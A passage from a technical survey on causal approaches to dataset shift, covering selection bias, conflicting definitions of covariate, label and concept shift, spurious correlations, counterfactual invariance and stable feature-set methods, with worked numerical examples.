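The study supplies the first factor. Estimating the second requires images and doses from the population, but no tumour volumes. Suppose that, for a particular kind of image, 20 per cent of patients with a high dose and 60 per cent of those with a low dose have a large tumour. If 10 per cent of the study's patients with this kind of image have a low dose, the study gives the probability of a large tumour as 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. If half of such patients in the population have a low dose, the correct probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

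M can be any set of variables that, together with X, d-separates I from Y. Investigators can find out whether such a set exists with a single test. They take all the ancestors of X, Y or I that are available in both the study and the population, and check whether these variables, together with X, d-separate I from Y. Census records are one source of population data. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) proposes an algorithm that uses a causal graph to determine which outside variables a biased experiment needs.

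If X and Y both have arrows into I, no set of other variables can separate I from either of them, so these formulas do not apply. Knowing the exact inclusion rule can still make recovery possible. In the two-disease example, the hospital has 100 patients with disease X. If an engineer knows that the hospital admits everyone with either disease, and that 10 per cent of the population has X, the population contains 1,000 people, of whom 810 have neither disease. Investigators seldom know the rule so precisely. They may be sure that low earners report their incomes less often but not know by how much.

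Another option is to assume a mathematical form for the population. Part of a bell curve determines the whole curve, so a sample that omits everyone above some threshold can still be used to infer the distribution above it. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues use this idea to identify the average effect of a treatment without knowing where selection enters the graph. One of their results covers selection rules that always include or always exclude a given kind of case, and requires the logarithm of the population's density to be a polynomial. They also assume no hidden confounding. The conclusion depends on the assumed form holding for the excluded cases, which the included data can't confirm.

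### Detecting selection across environments

Bareinboim and colleagues note that selection bias is rarely detectable from a single study, but data from several environments can provide more evidence. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, show that a change in the selection rule usually alters the observed mechanisms of all the ancestors of I together. Suppose smoking causes cancer, and a registry starts enrolling cancer patients more readily. The share of smokers in the registry and the cancer rate among them will both change. If instead a hidden cause of cancer becomes more common, only the cancer rate among smokers changes.

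The STRUBI algorithm looks for groups of variables whose mechanisms tend to change in the same environments. If a group makes up at least 60 per cent of the set containing its members and all their ancestors, STRUBI attributes the changes to selection. Otherwise, it attributes them to a hidden confounder.

Nanavati and colleagues tested STRUBI on measurements of proteins and other molecules in human immune cells. To create selection, they kept only the 20% of samples with the highest levels of one protein, PKC, and then deleted PKC from the data. STRUBI correctly detected selection and found six of PKC's eight ancestors. When they deleted PKC without filtering the samples, it correctly detected a hidden confounder. In simulations with 3 to 13 variables and twice as many environments as variables, it did better than five competing methods.

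The method assumes that mechanisms change rarely and independently, and it needs many environments to detect which ones change together. It also can't always distinguish selection from confounding. If a hidden confounder affects both smoking and cancer, a change in it alters the same two mechanisms as a change in the registry's enrolment, and STRUBI would report selection. The simulations excluded confounders of this kind, so the reported accuracy does not cover the hardest cases.

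## One name, several meanings: how terminology hides the causal direction

Covariate shift, label shift, concept shift and selection bias each have more than one definition in the literature. Many of the conflicts arise because a definition leaves out which variable causes which.

### Where the names come from

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000 for a difference in input distribution between the observed data and the evaluation data. The term "dataset shift" first appeared in the 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues). Its preface defines covariate shift by probabilities alone, as a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same.

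In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey instead matches each kind of shift with a causal graph. He defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) when X causes Y. His example is a prognosis that predicts lung cancer five years ahead from current smoking. Storkey warns that a model of P(Y | X) can predict well whichever way the arrow points, as long as nothing changes, so good accuracy in the training environment is no evidence that the model will stay accurate after a shift.

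Two of Storkey's other terms are easy to misread today. He uses "domain shift", now a common synonym for dataset shift, for a change in how the features are measured or described, such as a change in a camera's brightness setting, while the relation between the underlying quantity and the label stays the same. He uses "source component shift" for a change in the proportions of data from different sources, such as the factories that supply a product. In the simplest version, nobody records which source each case came from, so the source is a hidden cause whose distribution changes. Kusner and colleagues later addressed this situation with proxies.

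Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, compared the definitions then in use and found that some contradicted each other. Two of the researchers had themselves published opposite definitions of covariate shift. Rocío Alaiz-Rodríguez's required P(Y | X) to stay the same, while Nitesh Chawla's required it to change. The group proposed to settle such conflicts by tying each name to a causal direction:

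| What changes | X → Y problems | Y → X problems |
|---|---|---|
| only the distribution of the cause | covariate shift: P(X) changes, P(Y \| X) does not | prior probability shift: P(Y) changes, P(X \| Y) does not |
| only the distribution of the effect given the cause | concept shift: P(Y \| X) changes, P(X) does not | concept shift: P(X \| Y) changes, P(Y) does not |
| both | no name | no name |

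Moreno-Torres and colleagues left the last row unnamed because they thought such shifts were rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. A year later, Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues solved the Y → X case, called generalized target shift, under their location-scale assumption.

These definitions only help people who agree on the causal direction. Moreno-Torres and colleagues class credit card fraud as X → Y, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could also argue that a thief's use of a stolen card causes the unusual purchases. The direction would then be Y → X, and the same change in the data would have a different name.

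### One event under two names

Suppose again that the prevalence of the disease rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while the scanner stays the same. The two factorizations describe this event differently:

| Factorization | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y) P(X \| Y) | prevalence 0.1; sensitivity 0.9, false-positive rate 0.1 | prevalence 0.5; sensitivity 0.9, false-positive rate 0.1 |
| P(X) P(Y \| X) | sign in 18% of patients; risk 0.5 with it, 0.012 without | sign in 50% of patients; risk 0.9 with it, 0.1 without |

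This is a pure label shift in the first factorization, and the prior correction fixes the model without target labels. In the second, P(Y | X) has changed, so it is a concept shift in the common broad sense. P(X) has changed too, so someone who wrongly treated diagnosis as an X → Y problem would place the event in the bottom row of the first table, among the shifts that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve.

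Covariate shift can also look like generalized target shift when described from the label's side. If the share of smokers rises from 20 to 50 per cent while the disease rate stays at 10 per cent among smokers and 2 per cent among non-smokers, this is covariate shift. But the prevalence of the disease rises from 3.6 to 6 per cent, and the share of smokers among the ill rises from 56 to 83 per cent.

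The word "concept" adds to the confusion. Under label shift, a rise in a disease's prevalence changes P(Y | X) but not the definition of the disease. González and colleagues observe that it seems natural to assume, wrongly, that P(Y | X) stays the same because the meaning of the class has not changed.

### Why one of the conditionals has to change

P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) cannot both stay the same when P(Y) changes, apart from some degenerate cases. To prove this, suppose that every label occurs in both environments and that both conditionals are the same in the two. Take two labels, y and y′, and a feature value x that can occur with either of them. In each environment, Bayes' rule gives

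P(y | x) / P(y′ | x) = [P(x | y) / P(x | y′)] · [P(y) / P(y′)].

The left side and the first ratio on the right are the same in both environments, so the last ratio, P(y)/P(y′), must be the same too. If there are only two labels, their probabilities add up to one, so this ratio determines both and P(Y) cannot have changed.

With more labels, if y shares a feature value with y′, and y′ shares one with y″, all three keep the same proportions relative to each other. P(Y) can therefore change only if the labels fall into groups that have no feature values in common. The total share of each group can then change without affecting either conditional, as long as the proportions within each group stay the same.

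With two labels, this exception means the features determine the label with certainty. If the scan had a sensitivity of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0, everyone with the sign would be ill at any prevalence, and a rise in prevalence would be both a label shift and a covariate shift. With three labels, suppose a throat test identifies strep without error but cannot distinguish a cold from influenza. If strep falls from 40 to 10 per cent of cases, and colds and influenza each rise from 30 to 45 per cent, neither conditional distribution changes.

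González and colleagues describe the two-label exception using two classes whose features fall in separate intervals. To stop the shift categories from overlapping, they require P(X | Y) to change in covariate shift. They also describe P(Y | X) as unchanged when a model is trained on all ten handwritten digits and then given only 0s and 1s. This is true only if every image clearly shows one digit, because a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 in the training data has to be a 1 in the new data.

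Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe prior probability shift in their closing summary as a change in P(Y) that leaves P(Y | X) the same, which contradicts their earlier definition. If P(Y | X) stays the same, P(Y) can change only because P(X) does, so the summary describes a kind of covariate shift. This is probably a slip, but an engineer who relied on the summary would see no reason to correct the model after a rise in prevalence.

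*SHIFT15M* (Kimura, Nakamura and Saito, 2021), which introduces a dataset of 15 million fashion images, defines concept drift as a change in P(Y | X) or in P(X | Y). If neither conditional changes, the joint distribution can't change either, unless the labels fall into groups that share no inputs. Apart from that exception, the definition covers every dataset shift, including covariate shift and target shift, which the paper lists as separate types.

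### The same word for different mechanisms

Suppose the hospital buys a worse scanner, and sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while prevalence and the false-positive rate both stay at 0.1. The risk for patients with the sign falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the risk for those without it rises from 0.012 to 0.047. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues would call this conditional shift, Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call it concept shift, and Storkey would call it domain shift.

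*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris et al., 2022) uses "covariate shift" for any arrow S → X. It calls the usual sense, in which only P(X) changes, "exclusive covariate shift". In one of the paper's applications, a skin condition causes the appearance of a photograph, so a different camera produces a covariate shift in the broader sense, and this generally changes P(Y | X). An engineer who assumed the usual sense and reweighted the photographs would be wrongly assuming that P(Y | X) had stayed the same.

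Schrouff and colleagues likewise use "label shift" for any arrow S → Y. Their term covers a change in prevalence, a change in how the labels are obtained, and, when the features cause the label, target-mechanism shift. In that last case the prior correction is generally wrong, because P(X | Y) changes as well. They use "exclusive label shift" for what is usually called label shift.

González and colleagues also give a damaged sensor as an example of covariate shift, but they assume that P(Y | X) and P(Y) both stay the same. The yes-or-no scan cannot shift this way. Prevalence is the average of the two risks, weighted by the shares of patients with and without the sign, so fixing the prevalence and both risks also fixes those shares. Richer features can meet the conditions, but a sensor that measures the same patients less accurately would usually change P(Y | X).

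Ghodsi and Ntoutsi (2023), in *Affinity Clustering Framework for Data Debiasing Using Pairwise Distribution Discrepancy*, repeat the rule that covariate shift occurs only in X → Y problems, but they read the arrow as "Y given X" rather than "X causes Y". Any joint distribution can be factored into P(X) and P(Y | X), so under their reading the rule excludes nothing.

### Concept shift without a changed concept

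*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for models that learn from network data, such as molecules. It defines concept shift as a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. One of its datasets turns images of coloured handwritten digits into networks and creates concept shift by changing how strongly each colour correlates with each digit.

A simplified version has two equally common digits, 0 and 1. In training, 90 per cent of the 1s and 10 per cent of the 0s are red, and in use these shares are reversed. The probability that a red image shows a 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The shape still determines the digit in the same way, but the distribution of colour given the label has changed, so this is a conditional shift in the colour.

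Gui and colleagues acknowledge that P(X) inevitably changes too. In the example, half the images are red in both training and use, but the share that are red and show a 1 falls from 45 per cent in training to 5 per cent in use. Gui and colleagues also assume that features such as the shape fully determine the label. If so, P(Y | shape, colour) is the same in training and in use, and the change is a covariate shift by their formal definitions. P(Y | X) changes only for a model that doesn't fully use the shape.

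### Real and virtual drift

Researchers who study data streams often divide drift into "real" drift, in which P(Y | X) changes, and "virtual" drift, in which only P(X) does. Ghodsi and Ntoutsi accordingly call covariate shifts virtual. Despite its harmless-sounding name, virtual drift more than doubled the error of the straight line fitted to Y = X².

"Real" drift combines label shift, conditional shift and target-mechanism shift, which need different repairs.

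### Selection bias with nobody missing

In economics, "selection bias" can mean that people with different prospects choose different treatments. Suppose job training raises everyone's yearly income by $2,000, and ambitious people earn $10,000 more than others whether or not they train. If 80 per cent of those who enrol are ambitious, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't, those who enrol earn $8,000 more on average. Economists call the extra $6,000 selection bias, but in a causal graph it comes from a confounder, training ← ambition → income, and it can arise even when the data include every person in the population.

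The remedy is to compare people with the same level of ambition, whereas the earlier income survey needed outside information about people who did not reply. Economists also use the name for missing data. Storkey credits the economist James Heckman with first solving, in 1974, the problem of a sample that depends on the outcome.

Machine-learning researchers have also used "sample selection bias" as a synonym for covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reject this usage and treat selection as a possible cause of shift. They distinguish four types of selection, with names adapted from research on missing data. Selection is "missing completely at random" if it depends on neither X nor Y. It is "missing at random" if it depends only on X, a confusing name because such selection isn't random in the everyday sense. It is "missing at random-class" if it depends only on Y, and "missing not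 at random" in all other cases.

Selection by X is also narrower than covariate shift. Selection can only remove cases from the population, so it cannot produce a training set with inputs the population lacks. For example, if a children's hospital uses a model trained on patients of all ages, the change can be a covariate shift, but the training data are not a selected sample of the hospital's patients.

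### From names to mechanisms

In the table, "neither" refers to P(Y | X) and P(X | Y), and the entries leave out coincidences and degenerate cases.

| Name | Other names for the same change | What changes | Conditional that stays | Causal direction assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covariate shift | virtual drift, exclusive covariate shift | the mechanism of X | P(Y \| X) | X → Y |
| label shift | prior probability shift, target shift, prevalence shift, exclusive label shift | the mechanism of Y | P(X \| Y) | Y → X |
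| conditional shift | concept shift (in Y → X problems), covariate shift (as any arrow S → X) | the mechanism of X | neither, but P(Y) stays | Y → X |
| generalized target shift | none in common use | the mechanisms of Y and X | neither | Y → X |
| target-mechanism shift | concept shift (in X → Y problems), label shift (as any arrow S → Y) | the mechanism of Y | neither, but P(X) stays | X → Y |
| concept shift, broad sense | real drift | anything that alters P(Y \| X) | depends on the cause | none |
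| source component shift | latent subgroup shift | the distribution of a hidden cause U | P(Y \| X, U) | U → X and U → Y |
| selection by X | missing at random | who enters the dataset | P(Y \| X) | either |
| selection by Y | missing at random-class | who enters the dataset | P(X \| Y) | either |
| selection by X and Y | missing not at random | who enters the dataset | neither | either |

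## Spurious correlations from confounding, selection and side effects of the label

In the coloured-digit benchmark, a model can learn that red images usually show a 1, although being red doesn't make a digit a 1. Many datasets have an attribute like this in the input that doesn't cause the label, such as a photograph's background, the tone of a review or a mark that hospital staff put on a scan. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions pneumonia detectors that may rely on metal tokens in the image instead of signs of disease.

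The correlation between an attribute A and the label Y is spurious if it comes neither from A causing Y nor from a stable effect of Y on A, and can therefore change between environments.

### Three origins of the same correlation

Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of scans. The first is a specialist centre where 80 per cent of patients have the disease, and its staff mark 90 per cent of scans. At the second, 20 per cent are ill and staff mark 10 per cent of scans. Within either hospital, the mark has nothing to do with the disease. In the pooled data,

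P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.37/0.5 = 0.74.

If the hospitals swap their marking rates, the same calculation gives 0.13/0.5 = 0.26, even though the patients and the disease are the same as before. The hospital is a confounder, Y ← hospital → A, and the graph represents the change as an arrow from the environment node S into A. Conditioning on the mark opens the path S → A ← hospital → Y, so P(Y | A) is unstable.

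Selection can produce the same correlation through the graph Y → I ← A, where I is again the inclusion variable. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine a review collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only the excellent horror films do, genre and score become associated in the collection.

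The attribute can also be a side effect of the label, Y → A, through a mechanism that varies. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. They used words such as "not" much more often when the label was "contradiction", but other writers may not do this.

The scan example can have any of the three origins:

| Origin | Graph | How P(Y = 1 \| A = 1) becomes 0.74 | What turns it into 0.26 |
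|---|---|---|---|
| common cause | Y ← hospital → A | the hospital with more ill patients marks more scans | the hospitals swap marking rates |
| selection | Y → I ← A | half of all people are ill and half of all scans have a mark, independently; the dataset keeps every case where mark and diagnosis agree and 35% of the others | the dataset keeps every case where they disagree and 35% of the others |
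| side effect | Y → A | half of all people are ill; staff mark 74% of ill and 26% of healthy patients | staff mark 26% of ill and 74% of healthy patients |

In each row, 37 per cent of the cases are ill with a mark, 37 per cent are healthy without one, and the other two combinations make up 13 per cent each. Readers therefore cannot tell the origin of the correlation from a table of marks and diagnoses.

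A model rarely relies on such an attribute alone. Suppose it also uses the sign on the scan, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. For a patient with neither the sign nor the mark, it learns a risk of 4 per cent, but the correct risk after the swap is 24 per cent. In the pooled data, a model that uses only the sign gives a risk of 90 per cent for patients with the sign and 10 per cent for those without it, and both remain correct after the swap.

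If the mark is a separate column in a table, the engineer can leave it out or use graph surgery. In an image, the mark is a group of pixels, and it may be that nobody knows which ones. The engineer can instead let the model see the whole image but require its predictions to satisfy an independence condition that would hold if they were based on the sign alone.

### The independence that each origin implies

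Let C be the core features, the part of the input that is related to the label and that A does not affect, such as the sign. Any independence that holds for C also holds for every function of C, so d-separation gives the constraints on a predictor that uses only C. C ⊥ A | Y means that C is independent of A given Y.

| Origin of the correlation | If C causes Y | If Y causes C |
|---|---|---|
| common cause U | C ⊥ A, from C → Y ← U → A | C ⊥ A \| Y, from C ← Y ← U → A |
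| selection | C ⊥ A \| Y, from C → Y → I ← A | C ⊥ A \| Y, from C ← Y → I ← A |
| side effect | C ⊥ A \| Y, from C → Y → A | C ⊥ A \| Y, from C ← Y → A |

If Y causes C, conditioning on the label blocks the path whatever its origin. If C causes Y and the path comes from a common cause, the label is a collider, so the path is blocked unless we condition on the label. For example, Veitch and colleagues consider predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful. Suppose books get more positive reviews than clothes, and people who buy books also vote more generously. Then helpful negative reviews are more often about clothes, whose buyers vote less generously, so these reviews tend to be better written. Quality and tone are therefore dependent among helpful reviews, even if they are independent overall.

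Selection and side effects share the constraint C ⊥ A | Y, but they differ in how C relates to the environment. If marking habits vary between environments and the mark is a side effect of the diagnosis, C still has the same distribution everywhere. Under selection, the distribution of C may change, because choosing cases by mark and diagnosis makes the core features depend on the marking habits.

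Imposing the wrong constraint can make a model less accurate. The sign appears in 69 per cent of the marked scans and 31 per cent of the unmarked ones, because more of the marked patients are ill. A model that uses only the sign therefore violates C ⊥ A, although it is the robust model the engineer wants and is wrong for only 10 per cent of patients. A model that satisfies the constraint has to predict "ill" equally often in both groups. As with matched features under label shift, this makes errors unavoidable, here for at least 24 per cent of patients.

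### Counterfactual invariance

Engineers often look for spurious correlations with a stress test, in which they change an irrelevant part of the input and see whether the prediction changes. Replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food", for instance, should not affect the predicted sentiment of a restaurant review. Veitch and colleagues formalize this. Write X(a) for the input that would have arisen if the attribute had been a, with everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to A if

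f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′,

except in cases of probability zero. Ordinary data can't show whether this holds, because each example has only one value of the attribute. But the condition has consequences that ordinary data can show. For a counterfactually invariant predictor:

1. If the label causes the features, f(X) ⊥ A | Y.
2. If the features cause the label, and A and Y may have a common cause but selection plays no part, f(X) ⊥ A.
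3. If the features cause the label, selection may play a part but A and Y have no common cause, and the association is "purely spurious", f(X) ⊥ A | Y.

An association is purely spurious if, once we know the attribute A, the core features contain all the information the input has about the label. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) derives these independences for more general graphs, without assuming, for example, that the attribute is discrete.

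Veitch and colleagues impose the right condition by adding a penalty to the training loss. For C ⊥ A, the penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy between the predictions for A = 0 and those for A = 1. For C ⊥ A | Y, it is the sum of the discrepancies calculated separately for each label.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose a model predicts "ill" for men with the mark and women without it. If the sexes are equally common and sex is unrelated to the mark and the disease, the model predicts "ill" for half of the patients with the mark and half of those without it, whatever their diagnosis. The model therefore satisfies both constraints, but changing the mark reverses every prediction. Veitch and colleagues consider this gap a fundamental limit of observational data.

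Counterfactual invariance also helps under dataset shift. If only the confounder's distribution or the selection rule changes and P(Y) stays the same, then under the first or third condition, the invariant predictor with the lowest error in training is also the best invariant predictor in the target. When there is a common cause and the features cause the label, this result also requires that the association is purely spurious and that the effects of C and the confounder on Y are additive.

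The best invariant predictor may not be the best predictor overall. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a review whose greater length and detail make it more helpful to readers. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment cannot use these differences in length and detail, even if they are useful in every environment.

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, an early pretrained language model, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" to encode a random attribute that they correlated with the review's score. The label causes the text here, so the penalty applied within each label is the right one. With that penalty, the share of predictions that flipped when the researchers changed the attribute fell to 1.4 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for the best result with the other penalty.

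Another experiment used helpfulness votes as the label, so the text caused the label. The review's sentiment and the label agreed in 30 per cent of the training cases. An ordinary model did worse than chance on test data where they agreed in 80 per cent of cases. The penalty that matched the causal direction made accuracy more stable, but lowered it somewhat in the training environment. On reviews where the label caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

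### One fixed constraint is not enough

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combine these cases in one canonical graph. The core features C cause Y, and C and a set of attributes together produce the input X. The environment E, which they treat as a random variable, influences the attributes. An attribute can be related to the label through confounding, through selection or as a side effect of the label. It can also be independent of the label, like the camera angle in a photo of a digit. An independent attribute A satisfies both C ⊥ A and C ⊥ A | Y.

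They first prove that a predictor must satisfy the constraints that C satisfies. If it violates one, its error differs between some two distributions that fit the graph. The impossibility theorem then follows from comparing the constraints for each kind of shift. C ⊥ A fails under selection and when the attribute is a side effect of the label, C ⊥ A | Y fails under confounding, and C ⊥ E fails under selection. No constraint holds for every kind of shift, so an algorithm that always imposes the same one must fail on some dataset, even if only one attribute shifts. This may explain why, in earlier comparisons, methods that did well under one kind of shift did poorly under another.

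The theorem depends on the direction of the arrow between C and Y. In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues list the constraints for graphs in which the label causes the core features, and the list includes C ⊥ A | Y for all four types of attribute. Someone who knows that a problem is anticausal, as in diagnosis from a scan, can therefore choose that constraint without knowing where the correlation came from.

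If the core features differ between environments, the constraints hold only within each environment. Pooling the two hospitals' scans could then make C and an otherwise independent attribute look related.

### CACM: reading the constraint off the graph

Kaur and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM):

1. For each recorded attribute, the user states how it relates to the label. For a dataset that doesn't fit the canonical graph, the user supplies a causal graph instead.
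2. The algorithm uses d-separation to find a set of variables, possibly empty, that makes C independent of the attribute. It also conditions on the environment if the data record it.
3. It trains a network on the usual loss plus one penalty per attribute. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy between the network's outputs for different values of the attribute, within each group that step 2 calls for.

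The training data must record the attributes, but the finished model needs only the input.

The tests used three image collections. The first contains handwritten digits that the researchers coloured and rotated. The colour agreed with the label for 90 and 80 per cent of digits in the two training environments, but for only 10 per cent in the test environment. The second contains photographs of toys taken under varying lighting and from varying directions. The third, Waterbirds, contains images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, to which the researchers added weather effects. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For Waterbirds, this is the accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where accuracy was lowest.

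| What shifts | Ordinary training | Best of 15 existing methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits: colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| digits: rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| digits: both | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| toys: lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| toys: viewing direction | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| toys: both | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| birds: background | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| birds: background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

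The best existing methods reached 50 to 62 per cent on the digits when only colour or only rotation shifted, and less than 50 per cent, no better than guessing between the two classes, when both did. CACM's advantage came mainly from the correlated attributes. When only colour shifted, it came close to 75 per cent, the maximum possible because the researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. When only rotation shifted, it did no better than several existing methods that already impose a correct constraint.

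Another test changed only the constraint. When the lighting of the toys was a side effect of the label, requiring C ⊥ A gave 72.7 per cent accuracy. The correct constraint, which requires C ⊥ A within each label and environment, gave 85.4 per cent. Conditioning on the label alone gave 79.7 per cent, because the environments contained different toys and C therefore varied between them.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were small by current standards. The comparison also favoured CACM because, on the digits and toys with correlated attributes, it received the colour or lighting of each training image, while the other methods received only its environment. On a synthetic dataset, Kaur and colleagues grouped the examples by attribute to give the other methods this information, and the best of them reached 75.0 per cent, compared with 89.3 for CACM. They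 tuned the settings of all methods on validation data from the test distribution, which an engineer facing an unknown shift would not have.

### When the origin is unknown

How a dataset was created often reveals an attribute's type. Kaur and colleagues classify region as confounded in a satellite image dataset, because ease of access affected which regions and land types the photographers covered. Data alone can identify the type only in special cases, for instance when the core features have the same distribution in every environment, all attributes are recorded, and those correlated with the label share the same origin. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that explicit causal assumptions are often too restrictive, and that unobserved confounders make them hard to verify.

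Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the constraint instead. Their method, SaCRL, trains a representation φ(X) and considers three candidates:

- φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, if the label causes the features.
- Y ⊥ E | φ(X), if the features cause the label and a hidden confounder acts through the features.
- φ(X) ⊥ E, if a hidden confounder affects the label and also reaches some of the features by another route.

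For each candidate constraint, the method measures how strongly the representation violates it. Training gradually gives more weight to the constraint with the smallest violation while also minimizing prediction errors. This should favor the correct constraint, which is compatible with good predictions, while a wrong one can hold only if the representation discards useful information. Minimizing prediction errors is necessary because a representation that ignores the input satisfies the first and third constraints perfectly.

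Behnam and Wang report that SaCRL recovered the true structure on synthetic data and on partly synthetic data from known causal graphs, and that it achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on three standard image benchmarks. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the method doesn't use the same constraint every time. The choice of constraint still assumes that the data come from one of the three causal graphs and that the environments differ enough in P(X), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) to distinguish those graphs. Two hospitals with similar patients and equipment may not differ enough.

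### Spurious correlations in pretrained models

Models trained on billions of captioned images still rely on such attributes, and making them larger does not reliably fix this. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 openly available CLIP-type models, without further training, on three tasks: ordinary image recognition; recognizing blond hair, where gender is the spurious attribute; and telling city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, could be misleading. The last two tasks were scored by accuracy on the worst group.

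| Rank correlation with the score | Ordinary recognition | One spurious attribute | Two spurious attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When only model size varied, larger models scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower on the car task. Scores rose about as often as they fell, so this is better evidence that size doesn't help than that it hurts. Training data mattered more. Models trained on a filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7 per cent on the car task, against 54.1 for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The researchers attribute the whole gap to the filtering, but the two groups also differ in architecture, which may be a confounder. The study covered models of at most 3.6 billion parameters.

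Yang and colleagues tested larger models that answer questions about images, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human reviewers screened these errors and found 194 that seemed to come from a spurious cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. The researchers then generated pictures with and without each cue and kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

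All 15 models scored between 15 and 38 per cent on the original 124 questions, below the 41 per cent expected from guessing, and between 64 and 85 per cent on ordinary questions from the same sources. But the researchers had selected questions that a strong model got wrong, so the low scores exaggerate the problem. The generated pictures are a fairer test, although they were also filtered. o3 scored 50 per cent on those with a cue, compared with 85 per cent on ordinary questions. The results show that leading models of early 2025 made such errors, but not how often they occur in normal use.

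Training one open model on generated pictures with some of the cues raised its accuracy on questions with other cues from 35 to 78 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, which suggests it had been using the same cues to answer correctly. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead addresses correlations that further training introduces, and aims to remove them without removing the underlying factors.

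Much of the recent work on spurious correlations in language models concerns reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers during its training. Length is a common spurious attribute. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) groups answers by length and penalizes the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' predicted rewards, the same penalty that Veitch and colleagues use for C ⊥ A. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal factors and reports rewards that hardly vary with length on mathematical reasoning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels the pair a tie, so that features such as bullet points don't raise the reward of an irrelevant answer.

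The causal graph determines whether the length penalty is appropriate. The text of an answer causes the rater's preference, so C ⊥ A is the right constraint if length and preference are correlated only through a common cause, such as the type of question. If raters prefer longer answers because longer answers contain more useful detail, the penalty removes information that the reward model needs.

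## Stable feature sets and graph surgery: predictors for specified mechanism changes

Importance weights and prior correction need data from the new environment. A company that supplies a diagnostic model to many hospitals can't collect such data for every future customer, but it may know which mechanisms are likely to differ. For example, prescription habits vary between hospitals, but the effect of aspirin on pain doesn't. The company can draw a causal graph, add arrows from the environment node S to the mechanisms that may change, and build a predictor that doesn't depend on them.

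### Choosing among stable feature sets

The simplest approach is to select features. With p recorded features there are 2ᵖ possible sets, and d-separation shows which of them give a stable conditional. The engineer then chooses the stable set with the lowest error on held-out source data.

If the label's mechanism doesn't change and the data include all its direct causes, the set of direct causes always passes the test. Other stable sets are often more accurate, because they can include effects of the label whose mechanisms stay the same. In the earlier example where only the share of smokers changes, predicting from smoking alone gives every smoker a risk of 10 per cent. Adding the sign on the scan keeps the prediction stable and separates smokers with a risk of 50 per cent from those with a risk of about 1 per cent.

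### Finding a stable set from several environments

An engineer without a graph can look for features whose relationship to the label agrees across several labelled environments. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, do this for linear models:

1. For each set of features, fit one regression of the label on those features to the pooled data.
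2. Calculate the residuals, which are the differences between true and predicted labels, on held-out data.
3. Test whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment, and reject the set if the p-value is below a threshold such as 0.05.
4. Among the remaining sets, choose the one with the lowest held-out error.

Searching all subsets of ten features took about 1.6 seconds, but 30 features have over a billion subsets. For larger problems, the researchers search by adding or removing one feature at a time, which comes with no guarantee, or first use the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero.

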